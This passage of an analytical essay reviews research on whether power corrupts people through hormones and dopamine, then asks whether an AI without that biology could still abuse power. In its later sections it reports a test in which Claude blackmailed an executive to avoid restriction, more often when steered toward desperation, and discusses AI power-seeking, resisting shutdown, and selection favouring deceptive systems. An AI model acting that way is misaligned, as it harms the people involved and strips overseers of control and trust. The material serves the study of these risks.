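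Their statistical test doesn't establish this. It compared the subordinates who lied with the average of everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lying subordinates scored 4 for distress, the lying leaders scored 2.5, and both groups of truth-tellers scored 1. The test would compare 4 with an average of 1.5 and could find a clear difference, even though the lying leaders were halfway between the lying subordinates and the truth-tellers. With about 12 people in each group, the researchers also couldn't show that powerful liars felt no strain. Even if the true effect on cortisol were as large as the one they observed, a study would need roughly 80 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

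This is a working paper, which Columbia Business School's listing dates to 2009 without naming a journal. It still reached a wide audience through Harvard Business Review, where Berinato (2010), in *Powerful people are better liars*, told managers that the powerful are more comfortable lying. Carney and Yap also reported a change in cortisol in a few dozen people in their other experiment from this period, on power posing, but another team that tested 200 people did not find that change.

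If the finding is correct, it shows that lying is less stressful for powerful people, but not that they lie more, because the computer decided who would lie. The thieves were also following instructions, so they did not violate any norm of the experiment. Carney and colleagues suggest that people normally learn from the unpleasantness of lying not to do it again, and that those who don't feel it may lie more often. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but to test it they would have needed to give people repeated chances to lie and let them choose whether to.

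Calm and misconduct could also occur together for another reason. *The Burden of Power* reports that people in power respond differently to stressful situations when they see power as a responsibility rather than an opportunity. Awareness of responsibility can make a situation feel threatening even to someone with power. The calmest leaders may therefore include many who never took their obligations very seriously. These leaders might abuse their position more than anxious leaders do because of that attitude, rather than because they are calm.

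Stress can also push people towards dishonesty. A salesman terrified of missing a target has more reason to invent orders than a relaxed colleague does. In the cheating study by Lee, Gino and colleagues, the people who cheated most had high levels of both cortisol and testosterone beforehand, contrary to what the calming account would suggest.

Researchers could directly test whether less stress leads to more wrongdoing by giving some people a drug that reduces the stress response and others a placebo, then letting everyone choose whether to cheat. The drug could be metyrapone, which blocks cortisol production, or propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline. If calm weakens restraint, the people who took the drug should cheat more. Without such results, the claim is mostly conjecture, and there is no sound estimate of how much misconduct a given fall in cortisol would cause.

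### When the powerful feel threatened

Insecure power might corrupt people in a different way. A minister who expects to be dismissed may hide a mistake, get rid of a capable rival or steer public money to supporters. Knight cites earlier research in which people with high but unstable rank acted to protect it. His own experiment and Sapolsky's research on baboons both suggest that such people are under more stress than those whose rank is safe.

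But stress may accompany abuse of power without causing it. A leader who fears losing office may have higher cortisol, but also has more to gain from breaking a norm, because doing so might save their position. That incentive could lead to abuse even if breaking the norm feels as bad as before.

Knight and Mehta's experiment provides little evidence that the stress itself made people domineering. Observers who watched recordings of the speeches did not rate insecure managers as significantly more dominant than insecure builders. The builders, by contrast, became more dominant when they had a chance to rise. However, the experiment did not measure misconduct, and a speech about one's qualifications gives little opportunity to mistreat a subordinate.

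The account in which calm corrupts predicts that abuse will be worst among leaders who are safe in their jobs, while the account in which threat corrupts predicts that it will be worst among those about to lose them. Anyone who accepts both accounts without saying when each applies can explain any corrupt leader, whatever the leader's cortisol level.

To test whether stress makes insecure leaders take more money from their followers, researchers would have to make some leaders' positions insecure at random, in a game where taking money didn't affect a leader's chances of staying in charge. If the insecure leaders still took more, the incentive to keep the job could not explain it, and stress would become a plausible explanation. Comparing real politicians who can and cannot stand for re-election would not separate stress from incentive, because those who can't stand again also have less to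 fear from voters.

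## Dopamine and the claim that power is addictive

Popular writers often compare power to a drug. The publisher of Ian Robertson's *The Winner Effect* says power can be "as physically addictive as any drug". Robertson (2013) writes in *How power affects the brain* that a promotion will probably raise testosterone, which then increases dopamine activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps people learn from reward. Nayef Al-Rodhan argues on a University of Oxford politics blog that leaders get a dopamine high from power and crave it when they lose it. He also attributes George W. Bush's and Tony Blair's certainty about invading Iraq to extremely high dopamine, but cites no measurement of either man's dopamine.

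The addiction claim combines three others: power is rewarding, it changes the dopamine system, and this change makes people misbehave. Many people clearly enjoy power. But food and other natural rewards also raise dopamine, as the review *Is It Possible to Shift from Down to Top Rank?* notes, so a rise in dopamine alone doesn't make something addictive. Addiction usually also involves craving and a failure to stop despite serious harm.

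Robertson's evidence that power changes the dopamine system is indirect. He cites an experiment in which people who remembered having power over someone showed more activity in the left prefrontal cortex than people who remembered having little, but the experiment did not measure dopamine. He also relies on the original power-posing study, which reported a rise in testosterone that the larger replication did not find. Publishers Weekly called his book *The Winner Effect* fascinating but saw "no reason to accept any of the explanations offered".

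### Learning from surprises

Many dopamine neurons respond most strongly when something turns out better than expected. Researchers call the gap between outcome and expectation the reward prediction error. In its standard form, which engineers also use to train machines, it is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the learner's estimate of total future reward from its previous situation, s, and V(s′) is its estimate from the new situation, s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ raises V(s) and makes the learner more likely to repeat what it did, while a negative δ does the opposite. A simple rule adds αδ to V(s), where α is the learning rate.

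Suppose an official speeds up a builder's permit and unexpectedly receives a gift worth 10. The official had expected 2 from the situation and now expects 2 from whatever comes next, discounted by a γ of 0.9. The prediction error is 10 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = 9.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the official's expectation rises from 2 to 6.9, and speeding up this builder's permits becomes more attractive. The next gift produces an error of 4.9, and the one after that 2.45. Eventually the official expects 11.8, and another gift produces no error.

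This is a plausible way for corruption to become a habit, but it doesn't require power to damage the official's brain. The official has correctly learned that favours bring rewards. In the earlier model of a leader who breaks a norm, dopamine might raise v, the weight the leader puts on personal gain. Here v stays the same, and the official discovers a gain that the job made available.

The formula also conflicts with the idea that power gives a permanent high. A chief executive whose staff have obeyed every order for ten years should get little or no prediction error from being obeyed again. Cocaine, by contrast, raises dopamine even in someone who knows exactly what to expect, because it blocks the protein that removes dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells.

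Someone who loses power could still feel something like withdrawal. If the gifts suddenly stop, the official's prediction error is 0 + 1.8 − 11.8 = −10, a large disappointment. But the same would happen to anyone who lost a reliable source of income. Rulers also have practical reasons to stay in office, such as avoiding prosecution, so their refusal to leave is weak evidence of craving.

### What happens to monkeys that become dominant

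The most direct evidence that rank changes the dopamine system comes from macaques. Morgan, Grant and colleagues (2002), in *Social dominance in monkeys*, scanned 20 males that lived alone, then scanned them again after three months in groups. The radioactive tracer they used attaches to D2 receptors, a type of dopamine receptor. The signal is the ratio of tracer in a region of interest to tracer in a region without these receptors. *PET Imaging of Dopamine D2 Receptors in Monkey Models of Cocaine Abuse* (Nader and Czoty, 2005) gives the results for five dominant and five subordinate monkeys.

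| Eventual rank | Signal when housed alone | Signal in a group | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 2.49 | 3.04 | +22.0% |
| Subordinate | 2.40 | 2.49 | +3.9% |

The signal in the first scan did not predict which monkeys would become dominant, so the difference probably resulted from rank. The two groups' changes differ by about 18 percentage points, but this estimate is very uncertain because the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 10 points. However, Nader (2021), in *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse*, reports a similar increase in females that became dominant.

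The tracer competes with dopamine for the receptors, so its signal rises if the brain has more receptors or less dopamine to occupy them. Robertson cites the 2002 study as evidence that low rank depletes dopamine, but depletion should have raised the subordinates' signal, which barely changed.

When the researchers then let the monkeys give themselves cocaine, subordinate males took more than dominant ones. Science News' *Biology of rank* described the change in dominant males as fostering resistance to the drug. People who abuse cocaine tend to have low D2 availability. Long-term cocaine use lowers it in monkeys, whereas becoming dominant raised it. In an earlier study of 23 men who did not abuse drugs, those who enjoyed a dose of the stimulant methylphenidate had lower D2 availability than those who found it unpleasant.

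Dominant monkeys' weaker desire for cocaine doesn't show that they already got their high from rank, as someone who believes that power is addictive might argue, because many pleasant things reduce drug use. For example, monkeys choose cocaine less often when the alternative is a larger amount of food, but this doesn't show that food works like cocaine. Nader and Czoty suggest that dominance resembles an enriched environment, since dominant monkeys get treats, more grooming and freedom to move about. Any of these could have changed their receptors, even if the monkeys got nothing from controlling others.

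Later research makes the relationship between rank and drug use look less consistent:

- In females, dominant monkeys were more vulnerable to cocaine than subordinates, even though their receptors had changed in the same way as the males' had.
- Among males, the differences in both cocaine use and D2 availability disappeared after prolonged use.
- In *Social dominance in rats*, dominant males took more cocaine than subordinates, although they had more D2/D3 binding and less dopamine in part of the reward system.

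Roberts, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Sex, social rank, and nicotine co-administration shape cocaine- and cocaethylene-induced reinstatement*, studied relapse in 22 macaques with more than a year's experience of cocaine. The monkeys could choose between food and a switch that had once delivered a drug but now delivered only salt water. Once they had mostly stopped choosing the switch, the researchers injected them with cocaine or with cocaethylene, which the body makes when someone combines cocaine with alcohol. Both drugs led the monkeys to choose the switch again. Dominant monkeys chose the switch more than subordinates did after cocaethylene (p = 0.042). The difference after cocaine was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.084). Rank may therefore affect the start of drug use and relapse in different ways. None of these experiments tested whether monkeys crave rank itself.

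Dopamine may also help animals keep their rank. Yamaguchi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *The Roles of Dopamine D2 Receptor in the Social Hierarchy*, gave high-ranking Japanese macaques a drug that blocks D2 receptors, and the animals became less dominant. High-ranking mice responded similarly. So if rank and dopamine are associated in an established hierarchy, either could be causing the other.

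### Status in people

The evidence from people is much thinner. In a small scanning study published in 2010, Diana Martinez and colleagues found that people with higher social status had more D2/D3 receptor binding in the striatum. The researchers measured status, not power, and a correlation can't show whether status changed the receptors.

Inherited differences are a serious alternative explanation, because genes that affect dopamine receptors might also affect how far people rise in status. *Low status, humiliation, dopamine and risk of schizophrenia* cites a twin study that attributed about 67% of the variation in striatal D2/D3 receptor availability to genes. The monkey experiment largely avoided this problem by scanning the animals before they had a rank, but nobody has published a comparable study of people before and after they gained power over others.

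### Winning changes a circuit in mice

Experiments on mice provide better evidence that winning can change the brain. In the tube test, two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends, and the one that forces the other out wins. In *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance* (2017), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex that fired when a mouse made an effort during these contests. Activating this area with light made mice win immediately. Repeated wins gave mice a lasting advantage through a connection to this area from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the advantage carried over to a different kind of contest.

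The review *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior* describes experiments in which strengthening this connection with high-frequency stimulation raised a mouse's rank, and weakening it with low-frequency stimulation lowered the mouse's rank. Other researchers reproduced part of this result in *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit*, where activating the same prefrontal area made mice push more and tended to raise the rank of subordinates. In *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found that a related pathway from the thalamus to the cortex became stronger in high-ranking males and weaker in low-ranking ones.

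This is a real winner effect, but dopamine is not its central mechanism. The connection from the thalamus makes cells in the cortex more likely to fire, and the mice's rank followed the strength of that connection. The frontostriatal study also examined a pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Subordinate mice needed this pathway to push against dominant opponents, but artificially activating it did not make mice push more.

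Persistence in a tube is also very different from corruption. A mouse that pushes harder after a series of wins has learned to compete, and it has no norm to violate. If people do the same, that might explain why a successful politician is more willing to run again, but not why the politician steals after winning.

### Do dopamine drugs make people selfish?

Drug experiments can test whether changing dopamine changes how people treat others. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 86 healthy volunteers either a placebo or 150 milligrams of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between less money with fewer electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The volunteer always kept the money, but in half the choices an anonymous stranger would receive the shocks.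 The volunteers knew the researchers would carry out one choice at the end.

Leaving out an adjustment for loss aversion, the researchers modelled the value of switching from one option to the other as

ΔV = (1 − κ)·Δm − κ·Δs

where Δm is the change in money and Δs the change in shocks. The harm-aversion parameter, κ, shows how much weight a person gives to pain. Someone with a κ of zero would accept any number of shocks for more money, while someone with a κ close to 1 would give up a lot of money to prevent a single shock. Each volunteer had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

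On placebo, people were more reluctant to hurt the stranger than themselves. Levodopa reduced this difference (p = 0.040), and people who took it chose to give the stranger about ten more shocks over the whole task. But it did not significantly change κ for the stranger (p = 0.28) or the self (p = 0.75) separately. People on levodopa gave the stranger's pain about the same weight as their own, so they lost the extra concern for the stranger seen on placebo but did not become indifferent.

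A companion experiment found a stronger effect from citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin, another signalling chemical, than from levodopa. People on citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves, and the amount they would give up to spare the stranger one shock rose from 44 to 73 pence. If brain chemistry influences how leaders treat people, there is no good reason to single out dopamine.

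Experiments on sharing money suggest something different. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine*, which combines patient cases with a literature review, summarises three placebo-controlled experiments based on the dictator game. Sáez and colleagues published the tolcapone experiment in 2015.

| Drug | Effect on dopamine | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Tolcapone, 200 mg | Slows its breakdown, especially in the prefrontal cortex | More equal divisions, but no change in the total shared |
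| Pramipexole, 0.35 mg | Imitates it at some receptors | Women shared less with people close to them and more with distant people |
| Amisulpride, 400 mg | Blocks some of its receptors | Women shared less with people close to them, and men shared more |

Tolcapone did not reduce sharing, and amisulpride increased it only in men. If dopamine simply made people selfish, tolcapone should have reduced sharing and amisulpride should have increased it in both men and women.

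Crockett and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with the one for tolcapone. Caring more about a stranger's pain than one's own is a kind of inequality, so a drug that strengthened people's dislike of inequality would make them treat the stranger less favourably in the shock task and divide money more evenly in the tolcapone study. They may be right, but then the same change could make a leader fairer or less kind, depending on the choice the leader faces. The drugs also act differently, since levodopa gives the brain more material for making dopamine, while tolcapone slows the removal of existing dopamine.

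Dopamine can also rise when people defend a norm. *Balancing Risk and Reward*, a 2025 review, describes recordings from people with Parkinson's disease as they played the ultimatum game. They released more dopamine when they turned down an unfair offer from a human than when they turned down one from a computer. Refusing meant giving up money, so more dopamine does not always accompany greed.

None of these drug experiments varied how much power people had. In the shock task, for example, everyone decided what someone else would suffer, so the results can't show whether levodopa would affect powerful people more than others. The samples were also small, and effects found in small drug experiments can disappear in larger ones, as happened in the trial that gave testosterone to 1,000 men.

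### Hubris syndrome

The idea that power changes people's brains has also led to a proposed diagnosis. In 2009 David Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, and Jonathan Davidson described "hubris syndrome" after studying US presidents and UK prime ministers from the previous 100 years. They used biographies and other historical records, not brain scans or clinical examinations. They regarded the syndrome as an acquired personality disorder that develops only after someone has held substantial power for some time.

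Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, explains their criteria. There are 14, of which a leader has to meet at least three. Nine overlap with the criteria for narcissistic, antisocial or histrionic personality disorder. At least one of the three has to come from the five that Owen and Davidson considered unique to the syndrome:

- identifying so closely with the nation or organisation that its interests and the leader's own seem identical
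- speaking in the third person or using the royal "we"
- an unshakeable belief that a court would vindicate the leader
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- such confidence in the moral rightness of a plan that cost and practicality seem unimportant

This rule is so flexible that two leaders can receive the same diagnosis without sharing a symptom. Of the 364 ways to choose three criteria from 14, 280 include at least one of these five. Hindsight also makes diagnosis harder, because biographers may call a gamble bold if it succeeded and reckless if it failed.

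Selten supports further research on the syndrome but criticises the criteria, some of which combine several symptoms. He would require both grandiosity and a new or much stronger tendency towards irresponsibility, impulsiveness, recklessness or poor planning. He acknowledges that hubristic leaders are very unlikely to consent to an examination, so researchers can't use the normal method of having several clinicians interview the same person and comparing their conclusions.

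Some researchers have studied leaders' speech instead. Selten cites studies in which leaders considered hubristic used "we" more often relative to "I", and *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* looked for similar signs in the spontaneous speech of Hungarian prime ministers. But using the royal "we" is one of the criteria for hubris syndrome, so finding it in leaders with the diagnosis is weak confirmation. A prime minister may also say "we" because a cabinet made the decision.

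It is also unclear whether power creates these traits. Selten thinks most affected leaders functioned well beforehand, since open contempt for others makes it hard to win elections. *Power and Autistic Traits* suggests that power may instead strengthen tendencies that were already unusually strong. Studying leaders after they lose power could help settle the question. Some supporters of the diagnosis assume the syndrome then fades, but Selten knows of no systematic follow-up and says anecdotes suggest that a lack of self-criticism often persists.

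Even if the syndrome is real, we can learn little from it about dopamine, which isn't among the criteria, or about corruption. A leader may steal quietly for decades without being grandiose, or be grandiose and ruin a country without taking any money. Selten recommends banning anyone from leading a country for more than eight years, but the case for such a limit doesn't depend on his diagnosis. A leader who stays longer has more time to appoint loyal judges and remove rivals, and may become reckless simply because nobody is left to punish them.

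## The argument that an agent without this biology would not be corrupted

Nobody has shown that hormones or dopamine explain much of the abuse of power, but the tendency could be biological all the same. Evolution might have built it into the human brain, in which case an AI, which did not evolve, might lack it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes this argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). Power could no more corrupt a well-designed AI, he writes, than the AI could start to "bleed red blood". The argument runs as follows:

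1. Humans evolved a disposition to exploit power once they have it.
2. This disposition depends on specific evolved machinery in the brain and body.
3. An AI has neither the evolutionary history nor the machinery.
4. Therefore, power would not change an AI in that way.

Even if this narrow conclusion is true, an AI might abuse power for some other reason, just as a house without gas can't have a gas explosion but can still burn down. To conclude that power would not corrupt an AI at all, one also has to assume that only this evolved machinery produces such conduct.

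Yudkowsky limits his claim to a "Friendly AI", roughly one whose designers have succeeded in giving it good values. He says the tendency to be corrupted by power would not spontaneously appear in such an AI's code. But a language model's dispositions come from its training rather than its code, and the training text includes many stories of people abusing power.

### The sincere revolutionary

Yudkowsky had given an evolutionary explanation in an earlier essay. In a small tribe, a man who used power to take several wives and feed his own children better would have left more descendants. He could hardly have won power by announcing this plan, and people are imperfect liars, so a man who sincerely believed that the current leaders were corrupt and that the tribe needed him instead would have been more convincing. If he then enjoyed power and felt that he deserved its rewards, he would have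 had more children without planning to exploit anyone.

On this account, people can't foresee their own corruption, which is why Yudkowsky describes humans as running on "corrupted hardware". In his view, anyone who thinks that seizing power would benefit everyone should distrust the thought, because a person with the evolved disposition would think so whether or not it was true. He therefore recommends a flat rule against cheating to seize power, even for the good of the tribe. He would exempt a society of AIs with well-calibrated judgement from the principle that ends don't justify means. If AIs turn out to have their own bias towards power, this exemption would remove a safeguard they need as much as people do.

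Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is a personal experience. After a reporter wrote a hostile article about him, he wrote his own account. While writing it, he realised that he could give only his side and make the reporter look bad, and that nobody would challenge him. The thought alone gave him a sudden surge of pleasure, which he compares to the high of discovery or of altruism. He sat still and resisted it, and it faded after a few minutes.

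This is one person's report of a feeling, and the feeling may not have been about power. As one reader pointed out, Yudkowsky was also resisting the temptation of revenge. Still, the episode suggests that imagining unchecked power can be rewarding, even without a contest or promotion, and that people can recognise the temptation and refuse it, as Yudkowsky emphasises.

The evolutionary story is conjecture too. Yudkowsky acknowledges that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian and to restrain any man who tries to rise far above the others. If few of our ancestors ever had much power, natural selection had little opportunity to shape what they did with it.

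### Causes that could affect any agent

Readers discussing the two essays proposed explanations that don't require a special adaptation. In one, morality is a way of settling conflicts between agents of roughly equal power. Each agent keeps to the rules because fighting everyone else would be worse for it. A much stronger agent can push the others aside, so it has less reason to compromise. This incentive could arise among any agents whose aims conflict. However, the explanation assumes that the agent had kept to the rules only because doing so benefited it. An agent that valued promise-keeping for its own sake could still keep its promises after it became powerful.

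Ordinary learning may also explain how power corrupts. People and animals test boundaries to find out what they can get away with, and someone in power can get away with more. A learner that explores and repeats whatever brings reward could become corrupt without any drive directed at power.

Gaining power can also make an old habit corrupt. One reader remarked that doing favours for friends makes a builder a good friend but a politician corrupt. Similarly, an AI agent that uses any spare computing time for its own tasks is a minor nuisance on one laptop, but if it did the same while running a shared data centre, it would be taking from everyone else.

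Yudkowsky may be right about humans, but an AI could lack the evolved disposition and still be exposed to all three causes.

### An evolved disposition need not be hormonal

The weak evidence on testosterone and cortisol doesn't rule out an evolved disposition to enjoy power. People evolved a taste for sugar, which can be explained without testosterone. Genes could similarly build brain circuits that make power pleasant at any normal hormone level. The surge Yudkowsky described came with the thought itself, whereas cortisol takes minutes to rise. The trial that gave testosterone to 1,000 men therefore has little bearing on his account.

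For the same reason, an AI's lack of hormones isn't very reassuring. In the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, a rough extrapolation to zero testosterone removed only about half the effect of power. An AI would avoid the rest only if it also lacked whatever else makes people respond to power, which is much harder to check than whether it has hormones. Nobody has identified the human circuit that Yudkowsky's account requires, so nobody knows what its counterpart in an artificial neural network would look like.

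### What the machinery does

Dopamine matters to behavior because of the functions it performs, and something else could perform them in a machine. The question is which of the relevant functions have a counterpart in a language model.

| Function in people | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Dopamine helps people learn from reward throughout life | Reinforcement learning does a similar job, but mainly during training |
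| Hormones can keep the body in one state across different situations | None obvious, though the model can refer back to earlier text |
| Emotions change what people are inclined to do | Internal representations of emotions can change what the model does |
| Guilt and distress discourage wrongdoing | Training can discourage it, with or without anything like guilt |

Reward-driven learning has the closest counterpart in artificial agents. If a model had power in some of its training tasks and abusing it scored well, training would make the model more likely to abuse power, much as unexpected gifts could teach an official to sell favours. Developers normally keep a model's parameters fixed after training, so ten years in a powerful position could not change the model as they might change an official, unless its developers trained it again on what it had done there.

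Anything like a slow bodily state is harder to find. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for one in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity across that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity they could measure or strengthen while the model worked.

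Strengthening or suppressing these patterns changed the model's behaviour. In one test, it played a company's AI assistant that learns that an executive is about to restrict it and is having an affair. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the model used blackmail 22% of the time without intervention. This rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and suppressed the "calm" one, and fell to zero when they did the opposite. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised that it was in a test.

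But Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state. The vectors tracked whichever emotion was most relevant to the next few words, whether it belonged to the assistant, the user or a fictional character. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of conversation. On ordinary documents, though, it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

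A language model can seem to stay in one mood because it retrieves relevant parts of the earlier conversation at each step. If gaining power changed a model during use, the change would probably last only while the model could still read some record of it. An agent that kept notes between tasks could carry the change from one task to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues caution that their methods may have missed a persistent state.

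Critics doubt that these representations amount to emotions. Goldenberg and Gross argue that an emotion reorganises a person's attention, decisions and motivation for a sustained period, and that nothing in the Claude results shows this. They don't think emotion requires a biological body, since a frightened crowd can show the same pattern collectively. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotion concepts in any strong sense, because simple averages of word meanings reproduce much of the evidence. That criticism doesn't explain the change in blackmail. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that such effects occur because a model that has learned from human text how frightened people act uses that knowledge to predict a character's next move. Strengthening the idea of fear would therefore change the model's output even if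 it has no emotions.

Which side is right makes little difference to the victim of blackmail. It matters more to the argument from missing biology that a state inside the model affected its behavior in some of the ways an emotion would, without hormones or a body. The steering experiments did not vary how much power the model had, so they can't show whether power would produce such a state.

### Wanting power as a means

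Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, agrees that an AI need not share any human motive, but still expects many AIs to seek resources. An agent can achieve almost any goal better with more resources, and usually can't achieve it if someone switches the agent off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Even an AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi would have reason to acquire more computers and remove threats to itself. It might cooperate with people while that served its goal, but its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect that destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits.

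Power would seem to an observer to have corrupted the AI, but the AI's goal would not have changed. In the model of a leader who breaks a norm, the leader's options and gains would have grown, but the felt cost of breaking the norm and the weight the leader gives to gain would have stayed the same. Bostrom also warns against treating such instrumental aims as psychological drives. For example, people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do so.

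An agent without this biology might even resist the kind of corruption Yudkowsky describes. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has reason to protect them. If it noticed that power was giving it new desires, it would try to stop the change.

The two possibilities call for different precautions. If power gradually changes an agent, a time limit on its authority could end its term before it changes much, but taking power away later might not restore its earlier conduct. If the agent values power only as a means, a time limit offers much less protection, because the agent might stop cooperating on its first day. But it would cooperate again if that became the best way to reach its goal.

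Bostrom's argument doesn't imply that every AI will seize power. The effort and risk of acquiring resources can outweigh the benefits, especially among rivals of similar strength, and an agent's goals can include following a norm. The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that intelligence brings a desire for dominance. He points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program acts only on the board, where resisting its operators would gain it nothing, so it is weak evidence about agents that manage money or computers.

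### Selection could build the disposition again

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, and none of these requires biology. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will select among AI systems in much the same way. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The less scrupulous agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and competitors will copy it. Hendrycks expects such competition to favour selfish systems, which need not be malicious. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, even if the AI has no concept of a human.

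*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) summarises a reply that Boudry wrote with Simon Friederich. Boudry argues that selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind. Dog breeding involves variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, but most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which ones reproduce. Similarly, people still decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they mostly want helpful ones. Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that AIs could become dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human control.

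The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with dogs falsely reassuring. In passages that Boudry quotes, they object that breeders select animals for traits that don't affect human control, such as fur colour, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence. They add that many people can copy and modify openly released models, and that some will favour models that evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many breeders with different tastes is still not blind. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to have absolute control over AI reproduction.

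The absence of this biology might not be enough to keep an AI from being corrupted. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each lineage receives. If an AI's share depends on both its real usefulness and its success in deceiving people, selection favours deception as well as usefulness.

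A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Users control the reproduction of AI systems and never want to be deceived. An honest system is worth 8 to them, so they give it 8 units of computing power for making copies. A deceptive system is worth only 7 but seems to be worth 10, so it gets 10 units. If each starts with half the population and copies itself exactly, the deceptive system's share will be 56% after one generation, 75% after five and 90% after ten.

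Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement. Programming ability would be easier to measure this way than honesty in office, because people who abuse power often do so where others can't easily check. His model is also simplified and leaves out communication between AIs.

Selection could even recreate the pattern in Yudkowsky's story. There, the tribe judges a would-be leader before he has power. Developers likewise have to judge an AI before they entrust it with much. A system that behaved well while weak and badly once powerful would pass such a test, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. But this pattern would spread only if abusing power helped a system get copied, and developers who noticed the abuse would have good reason to retrain or withdraw the system.

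### Restraint may be missing too

Biology may also help restrain people. Goldenberg and Gross note that guilt moves people to repair the harm they have done. Empathy can make cruelty unpleasant, and some people find lying a strain. If the felt cost of breaking a norm depends entirely on such feelings, an AI without them would start with a felt cost of zero. At that cost, even the leader who took nothing in the earlier example would take all three units. Power could not lower the cost any further, so it would not have corrupted the agent, but the followers would still be harmed.

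This objection is less serious if feelings do little to restrain people. The experiment on powerful liars did not show that the strain of lying prevents lies. A machine could also show restraint without feeling discomfort, since training can make it favour other options.

There is some evidence that training does this. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, then scored the activities on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The model had similar preferences before post-training, but post-training lowered its preference for harmful tasks. However, these are stated preferences, and a model might act differently when it has something to gain.

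The steering results also bear on the theory that power corrupts by making people calm. Claude blackmailed less when steered toward calm and more when steered toward desperation, which resembles the account in which threatened leaders behave worst. But adding warm feelings would not necessarily make a model more ethical. When the researchers strengthened the "loving" vector, the model encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters.

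Restraint that comes from training might also fail in unfamiliar situations. If a model rarely controlled anything valuable during training, it may have learned to respect people's interests only while it was weak. Without any biological change, its reluctance to break norms could then fall as its power rose, as Bendahan and colleagues assume happens in people.

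## How a language model could learn the pattern from human text

For thousands of years, historians, novelists and journalists have described how powerful people behave, and language models train on much of what they wrote. A model could learn this behaviour from the text and reproduce it, even if it has nothing like the bodily causes that make people abuse power.

### From prediction to action

Pre-training rewards a model for knowing how powerful people act, because this helps it predict text. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and training penalises it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose many stories begin with a new governor receiving the keys to a treasury, and the governor steals in 60% of them. A model that gives theft a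 probability of 60% will predict these stories better than one that gives it 10%, even if only 10% of real governors steal.

Marks and colleagues describe a story that a base model completed. In it, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and David writes a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. This is a small abuse of power, since David controls something Linda needs and uses that control for his own benefit.

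Signs of power in the context can then change which persona the model writes as. For example, an instruction that nobody can overrule the model's decisions resembles text about autocrats more than text about clerks. If the model is running an agent, software carries out the commands it writes, such as approving a payment, so an agent writing as a corrupt official could actually take a bribe.

The model can learn the pattern without hormones because it copies what human biology produces, not the biology itself. Similarly, a model trained on match reports could learn that home teams win more often, even though a home crowd has no effect on the model.

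A simple example with invented numbers shows how much a shift in persona could matter. Suppose a model writes as a tyrant with probability w, and as someone more ordinary the rest of the time. The tyrant acts selfishly 80% of the time and the others 10%. The chance of a selfish act is

0.8w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.7w

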